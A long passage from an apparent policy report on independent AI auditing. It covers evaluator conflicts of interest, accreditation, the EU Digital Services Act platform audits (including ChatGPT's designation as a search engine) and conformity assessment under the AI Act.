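Bak-Coleman's clearest objection is that the checklist covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously" work for the provider or a direct competitor. It misses people who have just left such a company, have recently consulted for one or are negotiating a job with one. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks about interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman points out that when METR assessed Anthropic in 2026, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist correctly recorded no simultaneous employment. He also names a former OpenAI employee who contributed to a METR report covering OpenAI.

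He also objects that AEF-1 bars a provider from controlling its assessor but doesn't expressly bar the provider's competitors from doing so. Anthropic invested in the AI company Goodfire in 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its outside assessors. If Anthropic still has the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could still assess OpenAI. No public information suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. A guideline panel of the American Heart Association would let someone with a comparable tie join the discussion but not vote.

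The remaining objections are that the standard is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, that it cannot stop evaluators from worrying about future access, and that donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman illustrates several of these objections with an invented evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, takes money from their father's charity and accepts a job at the company while assessing it. The checklist has no specific question that would reveal any of this.

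The objection about employment is right, but the forum could easily fix the problem by adding two lines to the checklist, asking about employment in the past four years and any job talks. AEF-1 also contains a general duty to disclose potential conflicts, and Bak-Coleman learned about the job talks from METR's own published disclosures, which were more open than the checklist required. Still, a reader who looked only at the "No" on the checklist would have been misled.

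His argument about funding is harder to answer. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He considers this irrelevant because the public has to be able to trust the arrangement without knowing anyone's motives. His evidence shows ties, not biased findings, and a rule excluding every such tie might leave very few people able to test the most advanced models. But that supports the case for public money and does not show that the present arrangement is independent.

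Control over publication may matter as much as money. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, so readers know it is missing, but they cannot check whether it supports the conclusions, however independent METR's income may be.

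### A shortage of competent auditors

Independence is of little use if the auditor does not understand the system. *Ecosystem Requirements*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, describes a "substantial gap" between the demand for experts in responsible AI practices and the supply. An accounting firm knows how to sample records and protect evidence but may have few people who can test a recommendation algorithm, while a university laboratory may have the opposite problem. Joint teams help, but each subcontract makes it harder for readers of the audit report to tell who was responsible for which judgement.

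Britain's government has treated the shortage partly as a business opportunity. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), 524 companies sold AI assurance in Britain in 2024 and added about £1 billion to the economy. The roadmap suggests the sector's contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. Yet third-party firms make up a relatively small part of that market. The government planned an £11 million innovation fund and a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills auditors need.

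These plans might produce more auditors, but not necessarily strict ones. If buyers want assurance mainly to reassure their own customers, more competition could drive down fees and make audits more superficial. Buyers need some way to judge an auditor's quality as well as its fees.

The usual way to check auditors is accreditation. An accreditation body examines whether an auditor is competent and impartial, repeats the check at intervals and can withdraw its approval. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, makes this possible for one kind of AI audit, certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. It sets requirements for the certifiers, including what their auditors must know. ISO/IEC 42006 builds on a general standard that forbids certifiers to certify a management system for two years after advising the company on it.

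A company that wants a certificate can look for an accredited certifier, and each EU member state has a single, non-profit accreditation body. But the company still chooses and pays the certifier. ISO/IEC 42006 also concerns audits of management, so an accredited auditor may be well qualified to check whether a company reviews its bias tests but unable to run such a test.

Brundage and colleagues propose a separate accreditation programme for auditors of the most advanced AI companies, with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. An auditor might then be approved to test for cyberattack risks but not biological ones. This suits the field better than a single licence. It is difficult to decide who should assess the first applicants, since most of the people qualified to do so work for the organisations that would apply.

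### An auditor of auditors

Accreditation shows that an auditor can do good work, but not that she did so in a particular case. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges, reviews a selection of their audits and can fine or bar them. Fees from listed companies and brokers fund most of this work, so no audit firm can cut the PCAOB's budget.

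The Digital Services Act creates no licence for auditors and no body that regularly inspects their work, though the Commission can demand information from a platform's auditor.

The PCAOB's record supports having such a body but also shows its limits. In 2023, more than 20 years after Enron, its inspectors found that 46% of the audits they examined lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The share fell to 39% in 2024. Inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, so the figures overstate the problem across the profession. Still, auditors of AI lack the experience and detailed standards that these financial auditors had.

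For AI, the most useful task for such a body would be to recheck a random sample of audits, as worked in Gujarat, by having a second team repeat the tests on a stored copy of the system. In the earlier example, raising the chance of discovery from 2% to 20% reduced the necessary penalty by nine-tenths. Companies would have to keep the audited versions and give the second team the same access as the first, although they already hesitate to give one team that access.

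### Private firms in a public role

Beyond payment, Terzis and colleagues argue that a law requiring audits also recognises certain actors as legitimate auditors, and that decisions about how to resolve the law's tensions then move away from politics and research. For example, an accounting firm working under a contract with the platform and a tight deadline may decide in a footnote how many teenagers an age check may misclassify, though the public might expect a parliament or a court to decide this. Voters cannot remove the firm, and a teenager who disagrees has no right to appeal against its opinion.

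In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu warn that a badly designed audit can distract from the harms it is meant to reduce, or even excuse them. This is called "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing. In January 2021, for example, HireVue, which sells tools for assessing job applicants, announced that an audit by Cathy O'Neil's consultancy had found that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the report and objected that it covered one specific use and did not examine the facial analysis that critics had attacked. The auditors may have done careful work within their scope, but the company decided what the public heard about it. Audit contracts should therefore let the auditor correct a client's public claims.

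*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that poorly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. This could happen if, for instance, a law treated a certificate as a defence in court. An applicant who sued over the ranking tool would then have to overcome an audit that the defendant had commissioned. But the group's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessments could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise than purely internal reviews.

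Defenders of private audits reply that regulators do not have the staff to do all the work themselves. Terzis and colleagues cite an official estimate that many duties in Britain's Online Safety Act apply to 25,000 firms, and no regulator could test all their algorithms. Brundage and colleagues add that governments may lack the technical expertise and speed to supervise advanced AI alone. Both points are convincing, and a regulator that refused outside help would leave most systems unexamined.

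Regulators that lack staff have a reason to hire private auditors, but not to let companies choose them. A regulator could select the auditor, set the questions, pay from a levy and make the final decision itself. The Digital Services Act leaves the final decision to the Commission, which can investigate or fine a platform despite a positive audit opinion. But an overstretched Commission will probably look first at platforms with negative opinions, so a platform with a lenient auditor may be inspected later.

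## What the audits of large platforms have shown

Companies have published three rounds of audits under the Digital Services Act, at the end of 2024, 2025 and 2026, though some reports from the third are still to come. According to John Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 audits. The other two were FTI Consulting's audit of X and Holistic AI's audit of Wikipedia.

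### Results of the three rounds

In 2024, every report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. One negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative. That is why 84% of the overall opinions were negative, although only 11% of the conclusions on single obligations were, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG audits some of the platforms and so has an interest in the audits looking sound, but its analysis includes many unflattering results.

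The second round covered 23 services, four of them for the first time. Nineteen received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat a positive one with comments, and the pornography site Stripchat a fully positive one. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. Two more services, Temu and XNXX, had published nothing by early December 2025, but they were not necessarily late, because the Commission had designated them in May and July 2024 and the Act's deadlines gave them until at least the end of December.

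| Duty | Negative conclusions, 2024 | Negative conclusions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to contest it | 15% | 43% |
| Give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", officially recognised expert organisations | 0% | 23% |
| Process reports of illegal content promptly and carefully | 36% | 14% |
| Explain to users why the platform restricted their content | 26% | 5% |
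| Avoid manipulative design | 26% | 5% |
| Keep a public archive of advertisements | about 63% | 19% |
| Offer recommendations that do not use profiling | 22% | 0% |

Platforms had the most difficulty with the first duty in the table, which only 19% passed without comment in 2025. The drop from the year before may reflect stricter testing by auditors, since so many platforms are unlikely to have become worse at sending notifications.

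Across all obligations, the share of negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%, and the share of positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. Some of this improvement is probably real. For example, it is easy to check whether an archive of advertisements contains the required information, and the platforms had a year to add what was missing. But the percentages leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor replaces a negative conclusion with none, the share of positive conclusions rises even if the platform has changed nothing.

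Wikipedia's results, by contrast, got worse. The same auditor reviewed it in both years and reached no negative conclusions in 2024, but in 2025 Wikipedia had the highest share of negative conclusions of any service. The decline may have been smaller than these figures suggest, because the auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the Act and KPMG counted that conclusion once for every obligation in the article.

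The Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections or to users' health, are its most ambitious and its vaguest. Albert read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked procedures, such as whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. For example, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature's impact is critical enough to need a risk assessment before launch. They did not name any feature that should have been assessed, and to do so they would have had to decide what "critical" means.

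In the second round, 32% of the services passed the audit of their duty to assess systemic risks without comment, 45% passed with comments, 5% failed, and 18% received no conclusion.

In the third round, auditors also check commitments under the code of conduct on disinformation, and they can compare platforms with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now measure their own child protection against these guidelines. Nobody has yet published a count of the third round's conclusions.

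### One duty, several tests

A positive conclusion means little unless readers know what the auditor tested. Solarova and colleagues compared four first-round reports, three by EY (on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram) and one by KPMG (on TikTok). Two of the researchers read all four, about 180 pages, and recorded what each auditor tested, what evidence it cited, which limits it admitted and what it concluded.

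They looked at three duties. Platforms must let users choose between recommendation options, must not use profiling to target advertising at known minors, and must not target advertising by profiling people on sensitive data such as health or political opinions.

| Platform and auditor | Choice of recommendations | Advertising to minors | Sensitive data in advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy" | Found that advertisers cannot select sensitive categories |
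| Facebook and Instagram (EY) | Checked that the options were available and easy to find | Accepted the age that users state | Noted that contracts make another party responsible for the data |
| TikTok (KPMG) | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period | Gave no conclusion on the wider duty to protect minors | Tested whether a filter blocks advertisements with forbidden keywords |

EY's test of YouTube's recommendation settings was better than its test of Facebook's and Instagram's, because a setting that is easy to find may still do nothing. However, EY did not report how much YouTube's settings changed the recommendations. KPMG tried to establish whether TikTok's options had worked throughout the audited period, which is harder than what EY tested, but said it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to the recommender systems.

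Solarova and colleagues report that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted such limits, while the other platforms received positive ones although their systems were about as hard to check. This difference in conclusions does not show that TikTok gave its users less control than Facebook did, since EY never established whether Facebook's options worked.

The rule on advertising to minors applies when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. For Meta's two platforms, EY accepted the user's stated age as the basis for applying this rule. A 14-year-old who claims to be an adult therefore counts as one, and Meta can show her profiled advertising without failing the audit. Meta shows no advertisements at all to users it identifies as minors, but this protects only minors who gave their real age or whose false age Meta detected.

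Meta's definition has some support in the Act, which does not oblige platforms to process additional personal data to find out whether someone is a minor. But a platform may already hold data that makes a user's age obvious, and an auditor who accepts the stated age has no reason to look at it. YouTube's approach is more ambitious and uses several sources of data to distinguish minors from adults. EY concluded that it did so with "reasonable accuracy" but neither gave an error rate nor described the test, so readers cannot tell how often YouTube misclassifies minors.

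None of the three tests of sensitive data could detect indirect targeting. For example, an advertiser who cannot select people with diabetes could instead select people who watch videos about insulin pumps, and YouTube's restriction on categories might not prevent this. TikTok's keyword filter checks the advertisement and not the audience, so an advertisement with harmless wording would get through. EY's approach to Meta's platforms was the weakest because it relied on a contract, which establishes who is to blame for unlawful targeting but does not show whether it happened.

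Solarova and colleagues could compare only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests. They also left out X, whose auditor was the most critical in the first round. But differences between audit firms cannot explain all of the inconsistency, because EY tested YouTube very differently from Meta's platforms.

### Who interprets the law

EY's contract with Meta partly explains its approach. Daniel Holznagel, the lawyer who wrote the DSA Observatory's critique of the first round, found that the two companies had agreed EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. Meta was responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Holznagel found no case in the Facebook report where EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

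Some of these definitions are generous. Platforms must suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook sets the threshold at seven violations in a year, and the first penalty is a 24-hour block in the country concerned. The audit was useful in disclosing this rule, which nobody outside the company would otherwise have known, but EY did not comment on whether the threshold satisfies the law.

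The Commission's audit rules tell auditors to base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks, so EY can argue that it did as instructed. Holznagel replies that this rule can cover only the choice of metrics. The Act requires auditors to assess compliance with the Act itself, which they cannot do without deciding what its words mean. Holznagel's reading is better, because otherwise a platform could pass any audit by defining its duties narrowly enough. Auditors can do more, as FTI did in its audit of X when it ran readability tests to judge whether the terms of service were in plain language and published the benchmark.

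An auditor who does not first interpret a requirement can also miss an obvious problem. Very large platforms must offer an option for recommendations that are not based on profiling. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not save a user's choice of this option, so users had to keep selecting it. EY did not mention the problem. An auditor who had first asked what offering a choice requires would probably have tested whether the choice was saved.

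EY, KPMG and Deloitte also attached a broad caveat about algorithms to their reports. In its YouTube report, EY gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel calls this a white flag. The caveat may be mainly a precaution against lawsuits, since EY did inspect some of YouTube's code and documentation. Even so, nobody can rely on the report as evidence that YouTube's recommendation algorithm is safe.

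### Samples of 25

Auditors cannot read every moderation decision on a large platform, so their conclusions depend on how they draw samples. Sekwenz and colleagues compared the sampling methods in the 19 first-round reports. EY described its method in the most detail. It could test 25 cases of anything that happened more than 250 times in the audited period. For rarer events, it tested 10%, with a minimum of five. If a sample contained an error, EY tested at least 15 more cases.

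A random sample of 25 decisions can reveal a common fault but can easily miss a moderately rare one. If a platform mishandles 5% of its decisions, the chance that the sample contains no mistakes is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. The limit for errors in EY's report on Snapchat was 5%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake at that rate, EY would have needed 59 cases.

Small samples are sometimes enough. If software sends the same confirmation to everyone who reports a post, a few tests may show that it works. But moderation decisions differ by language, country and subject. A sample of 25 spread evenly over the EU's 24 official languages would contain about one decision in each, so the auditor could fail to notice that a platform moderates well in English but badly in Maltese.

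The other firms disclosed less about their methods than EY. KPMG drew larger random samples where it saw more risk. Deloitte combined statistical samples with its own judgement and did not name the mathematical models it had used to set sample sizes. Its report on Zalando, an online fashion retailer, mentions a test of 16 notices. Holistic AI used non-statistical methods in its audit of Wikipedia.

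Some platforms sampled more rigorously than their auditors. In its risk assessment, Snapchat said it draws random samples every day to estimate how much content breaks its rules, with a 95% confidence level and a margin of error of five percentage points. The best available figure on a platform's moderation may therefore come from the platform itself. An auditor could add a lot by having independent reviewers re-examine a few hundred posts from such a sample.

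### Obligations without a conclusion

In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's, in each case because of an investigation by the Commission. These obligations included protecting minors and assessing and reducing systemic risks.

EY, Deloitte and KPMG followed shared advice from the European Contact Group, a coalition of accounting firms to which they belong. In a position paper, the group advised auditors that in many cases they should issue no conclusion on an obligation the Commission is already investigating. Four platforms therefore received disclaimers of opinion on systemic risk in the first round: AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

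The auditors' stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence that they have not seen. In Facebook's case, EY wrote that without this evidence it could not obtain enough to form an opinion. Albert sees another motive, which is that an auditor who approves a platform could face professional or legal trouble if the Commission later finds a breach.

Holznagel objects that nothing in the Act allows auditors to skip an obligation because of an investigation. He considers and rejects three possible defences. If the findings are sensitive, the platform can remove them from the public version and still send the full report to regulators. If a platform refuses to cooperate, the auditor may have grounds to stop, but EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. A company might invoke the right not to incriminate itself, but companies have only a limited form of that right, and the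 auditors did not raise it.

The auditors' argument would also prevent any audit from reaching a conclusion, because the Commission might hold unseen evidence about any obligation, including those it has not announced that it is investigating. An auditor has to judge the evidence available and state its limits. A more modest version of the argument is that an investigation signals a serious problem, so an auditor needs more evidence. But this is a reason to test more. The Commission's audit rules require tests when an auditor has reasonable doubts, and Holznagel argues that the opening of an investigation should raise such doubts.

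Perversely, the practice also lets platforms avoid, sometimes for years, an auditor's judgement on the duties the Commission suspects them of breaching. As of the second round of audits, the Commission had not formally objected.

### How X got a different result

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over systemic risks. FTI, which carried out X's first audit, does not follow the industry coalition's advice and judged X's systemic-risk obligations despite the proceedings. It was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on systemic risk, one on how X had assessed its risks and one on how it had reduced them.

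According to Albert, one reason was FTI's finding that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithm, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately but did not produce that assessment. FTI also criticised X for presenting its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy purely as a safeguard. Under this policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but limits how widely they spread. FTI expected X to consider whether leaving the posts up also created risks.

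X then had to respond in an implementation report, where it refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It argued that the Commission was still investigating, that the meaning of the obligations was uncertain, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. This argument has some merit, since a company could spend heavily on a new risk assessment and then learn that the regulator wants a different one. But X did not have to wait for the Commission before handing over a document that it said it already had.

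For the second round, X replaced FTI with BDO, an accounting firm that belongs to the European Contact Group. BDO followed the group's advice and issued no conclusions on matters the Commission was investigating. On everything else, BDO issued positive conclusions, some with comments.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | FTI Consulting | BDO |
| Obligations under investigation | Judged, with two negative conclusions on systemic risk | No conclusion |
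| Negative conclusions on single obligations | Several | None |

According to KPMG, X still received a negative overall opinion because so many investigations were open. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason. Auditors thus handled the same problem in different ways, and neither result is evidence of how the platforms behaved.

Albert suspects that X wanted an auditor who would withhold its judgement. That is plausible, but X was free to change auditors, and AliExpress also did so that year. Whatever the motive, FTI's findings on systemic risk have had no follow-up, because the second report contains no conclusion on whether X has corrected the faults. The Commission could prevent this by requiring each new auditor to report on the previous auditor's unresolved findings.

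### Pornhub's two failed audits

FTI also audited Pornhub, with a different result because Pornhub kept the auditor. In both 2025 and 2026, FTI found that Pornhub did not comply with the duty to protect minors. The Commission had opened an investigation into this in May 2025, but FTI again reported its finding despite the investigation.

In its 2026 risk assessment, Pornhub again refused to verify every visitor's age. Scott and Jahangir report that it argued visitors would move to less safe sites and age checks would endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected this reasoning. Both concerns deserve an answer, because some visitors surely would go elsewhere and a leaked list of visitors could do great harm. But they are arguments for a private method of checking ages, and they do not make the site any safer for children.

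The Commission opened its investigation of Stripchat on the same day and over the same duty, yet Stripchat's 2025 report contained only positive conclusions. Stripchat may have protected minors better, or its auditor may have been easier to satisfy. Without a shared test, such as a fixed set of attempts to enter each site as a 15-year-old, nobody can tell from the reports which is true.

Pornhub's audits have made public both the company's argument and an independent auditor's rejection of it, but they have not changed the site's policy. An auditor can only make recommendations, so a company willing to fail every year can carry on until a regulator or court stops it.

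### What the audits have added to enforcement

By January 2026 the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information, and 15 of these had led to investigations, according to KPMG. One investigation had ended in a fine for X, and two had ended in binding commitments. TikTok withdrew a programme that rewarded people for using its app, and LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers use sensitive data to target people.

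Most of the Commission's requests concerned systemic risk, followed by recommendation algorithms and advertising. Content moderation came sixth, but auditors found breaches there most often in 2025. The audits therefore examine an area that the Commission has largely left alone. This is useful because a person who reports a threat and never gets an answer has a real grievance, even if no investigator takes it up. But auditors may also find more faults there because late notifications are easy to count. When auditing systemic risk, the Commission's main concern, they mostly checked procedures or gave no conclusion.

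Auditors did not warn of the problems that led the Commission to fine X and AliExpress. In the second round, no auditor gave any platform a negative conclusion on researchers' access to data, yet days after the reports came out, the Commission fined X partly for obstructing researchers. AliExpress's first auditor declined to judge the marketplace's handling of systemic risk, and the Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million in a case about illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods.

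The audits have helped in less visible ways. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how the Commission and national regulators reviewed the first risk assessments and audits to identify the most common risks. Regulators also learned the companies' internal benchmarks, such as Facebook's 72 hours for handling a complaint, and can now challenge them. Platforms corrected many of the simpler faults between the first two rounds, though the threat of fines may have prompted this as much as the auditors' recommendations did.

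On balance, the audits have checked paperwork and deadlines fairly well but algorithms poorly. The law does not fully explain this weakness, since FTI reached firmer conclusions under the same rules. Holznagel suggests that the Commission could treat an inadequate audit as a breach by the platform, which has a duty to undergo a proper one. This would give platforms their first reason to want a thorough auditor.

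### Auditing ChatGPT as a search engine

ChatGPT will be the next test for these audits. The Commission designated it as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI must meet the additional duties by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation is based on ChatGPT's web search feature, which 159.1 million people in the EU use.

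It is hard to define what an audit of ChatGPT should cover. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that only some of ChatGPT's users search and that many answers involve no search. Someone who asks about a medicine's side effects may get one answer based on web pages and a follow-up based only on what the model learned in training. The user may not notice the difference, but it could determine whether an auditor examines the second answer.

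The Commission does not appear to have separated ChatGPT's search and chat functions in its decision. Vermeulen and Lemoine see an argument for including both, because OpenAI must assess the risks of its service and of "related systems", and the chat function could be one. If that argument fails, they think the risk assessment should still cover how OpenAI designs and trains the model, since this affects the information that people receive. The broader reading makes more sense, because an auditor could hardly judge how ChatGPT presents search results without examining the model that writes them.

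An auditor could test, for example, which news sites ChatGPT cites during an election campaign, whether the cited pages support its answers, and how it responds to a teenager who searches for ways to lose weight quickly. A sample of 25 answers would be of little use for such tests because a language model's answers vary so much. OpenAI must also include advertising in its risk assessment because it has begun to sell advertisements in ChatGPT in Europe.

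Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine also narrows the audit. The Act's specific duty to protect minors, which Pornhub failed to meet, applies to online platforms and not to search engines. An auditor of ChatGPT will therefore examine children's safety mainly as one of the systemic risks OpenAI must assess. Unless auditors change their approach, they might only check whether OpenAI has documented the risk and listed some countermeasures.

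The first report is due around the end of 2027, but OpenAI may take up to three months to publish it, so the public might not see it until spring 2028. Outside researchers could be faster, since they can request data from January 2027. The German group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI-written summaries take readers away from news sites.

### The Commission's review of the Act

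On 4 December 2026 the Commission began evaluating the whole Act. It will accept comments until 22 January 2027 and aims to finish by November 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*. The evaluation will cover which services the Act should apply to, how it fits with other laws, and how several provisions have worked, including those on complaints, codes of conduct and reports of illegal content.

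The announcement does not list audits among these provisions, though the list is not exhaustive. The question of which services the Act covers could matter most for AI. If the EU decided to cover chatbots explicitly, auditors would no longer have to work out which of ChatGPT's answers count as search. But the evaluation cannot change the Act by itself. The Commission would have to propose an amendment, and the Parliament and the member states would have to agree, so ChatGPT's first audit will almost certainly be under the current text.

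The audit rules are easier to change than the Act, because the Commission adopted them under powers the Act gives it. It could require auditors to judge compliance with obligations that are under investigation, explain how they interpret each duty, and publish their sample sizes and error rates. These changes would address most of the faults in the first two rounds of audits, and the Commission could make them before the evaluation ends, without amending the Act.

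## High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act requires the main check of a high-risk AI system before it is sold, whereas audits of large platforms examine services that are already running. In most cases, the company that built the system carries out this check itself.

An AI system can be high-risk because of its purpose or its connection to a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the purposes in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example. The regulated products include lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if the product's safety law requires an outside check.

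An Annex III system can be exempt from high-risk classification if it only performs a minor task, such as sorting files by date. The exception does not cover the ranking tool, because the tool profiles people and the Act classifies every Annex III system that does so as high-risk. A company that claims the exception must document its reasons and register the system. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amendment of July 2026, shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

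### The two routes of Article 43

Under the first route, internal control, the provider does the whole assessment. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* requires three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines the technical documentation to decide whether the AI system also meets them, and checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. Annex VI does not bar the people who built the system from carrying out these checks.

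The second route, set out in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, has a notified body, chosen by the provider, examine the quality management system and the technical documentation. Where relevant, the body gets full access to the training and test data. It can demand more evidence, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run its own. It can see the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means have failed. An assessor who suspects that a model conceals something must therefore exhaust the weaker methods first.

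If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which may carry conditions. If it fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again. After certification, the notified body periodically audits the quality management system and may retest the AI system. Internal control under Annex VI has no equivalent follow-up. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, point out that it requires only a one-time assessment of the quality management system.

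| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in the other seven areas of Annex III, including hiring tools | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
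| AI in lifts, toys, medical devices and similar products | Whoever the product's own law specifies, using the AI Act's requirements as well | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in cars, aircraft and machinery | Whoever the product's own law specifies, once that law contains AI requirements | Depends on the product's law; by 2 August 2028 for machinery |

If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public supervisory authority assesses it instead of a notified body. The EU AI Act also lets the Commission extend assessment by a notified body to hiring tools and other Annex III systems without a new law. The Commission must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

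### AI inside regulated products

A company that makes AI-equipped lifts already has to go through a procedure to prove that its lifts are safe. The AI Act adds its own requirements to that procedure so that the company doesn't have to go through a second one. This is sensible, but the existing procedures were not written for AI.

Jacobs and colleagues mapped the procedures for each type of product and found two gaps. They work for the German Accreditation Body, which approves certifiers, so they have a professional interest in outside assessment, but both gaps follow from the texts of the laws. The first is that many procedures cover only the product and not the organisation behind it. That may be enough for a steel cable, but a system that continues to learn can get worse after the inspection, so much depends on whether the company monitors it.

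The omnibus closed this gap by requiring assessors of AI in these products to examine the quality management system as well, and to keep checking it. The Commission originally proposed dropping the examination of the technical documentation in exchange. Jacobs and colleagues warned that some assessors would then review only the organisation, not the AI system. The final text requires both examinations.

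The second gap, which remains, concerns AI in custom-made medical devices. AI in a product is high-risk only if the law governing that product requires an outside check, and EU law exempts most custom-made medical devices from one, even if a fault could kill the patient. The high-risk requirements, including those on data and human oversight, therefore do not apply to AI in the exempt devices.

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may do so only if it has also followed standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

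The omnibus moves machinery out of this arrangement and into the group that includes cars and aircraft, to which the AI Act applies only through their own laws. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. By August 2027 it must also specify where other product laws already give equal protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply. Companies will avoid duplicate paperwork. But product safety law mainly addresses injuries, so the Commission should examine closely whether it matches the AI Act's rules on bias.

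### The ranking tool on the internal route

Suppose the software company wants to launch a redesigned ranking tool in January 2028. The company must manage the risks to applicants' health, safety and rights, and examine the tool's training data for bias. The tool must keep logs, allow effective human oversight, and be accurate, robust and secure. The company must also give employers instructions that include the tool's level of accuracy.

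To test for bias against ethnic minorities or disabled people, a provider needs to know who belongs to these groups. EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. Under the omnibus, a provider may use it to find and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, is not enough. The provider must secure the data, delete it afterwards and keep it from "other parties". On a literal reading, this excludes an outside auditor hired by the provider. The auditor would have to write the tests and let the provider run them.

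The company then compiles the technical file, which describes the tool's purpose, its design, the origin of its data, the tests and their results, and how a recruiter can overrule it. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form. The company must keep the file for ten years, but neither employers nor applicants have a right to read it.

The quality management system covers who approves a new version, how staff test it, how they handle data and who is accountable. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may help the company organise this work, but it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. If the tool runs on another developer's language model, the two companies must agree in writing what information and technical access the developer will provide. Since the omnibus, breaching this duty can lead to a fine. The software company therefore has a better chance of learning about the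 model's known weaknesses before it vouches for the tool.

After the three checks of Annex VI, the company signs the declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in a public EU database. The entry includes the tool's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the declaration and the instructions for use. The journalist can therefore find out that the tool exists and who takes responsibility for its compliance, but perhaps not how it treats women returning from leave, because the instructions have to give results for particular groups only "when appropriate".

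Once employers use the tool, the company has to collect and analyse data on its performance. This post-market monitoring can reveal problems that no test before launch would have shown, such as recruiters at one large employer never opening applications ranked below the top twenty. The Commission was going to prescribe a binding template for the monitoring plan. After the omnibus, it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duty takes effect for hiring tools. Without a binding template, a company could tailor its plan to the product, but it could also write one too limited to detect any problems.

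The company must also report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination. But a company is unlikely to notice discrimination, and therefore to report it, unless its monitoring plan includes comparing groups.

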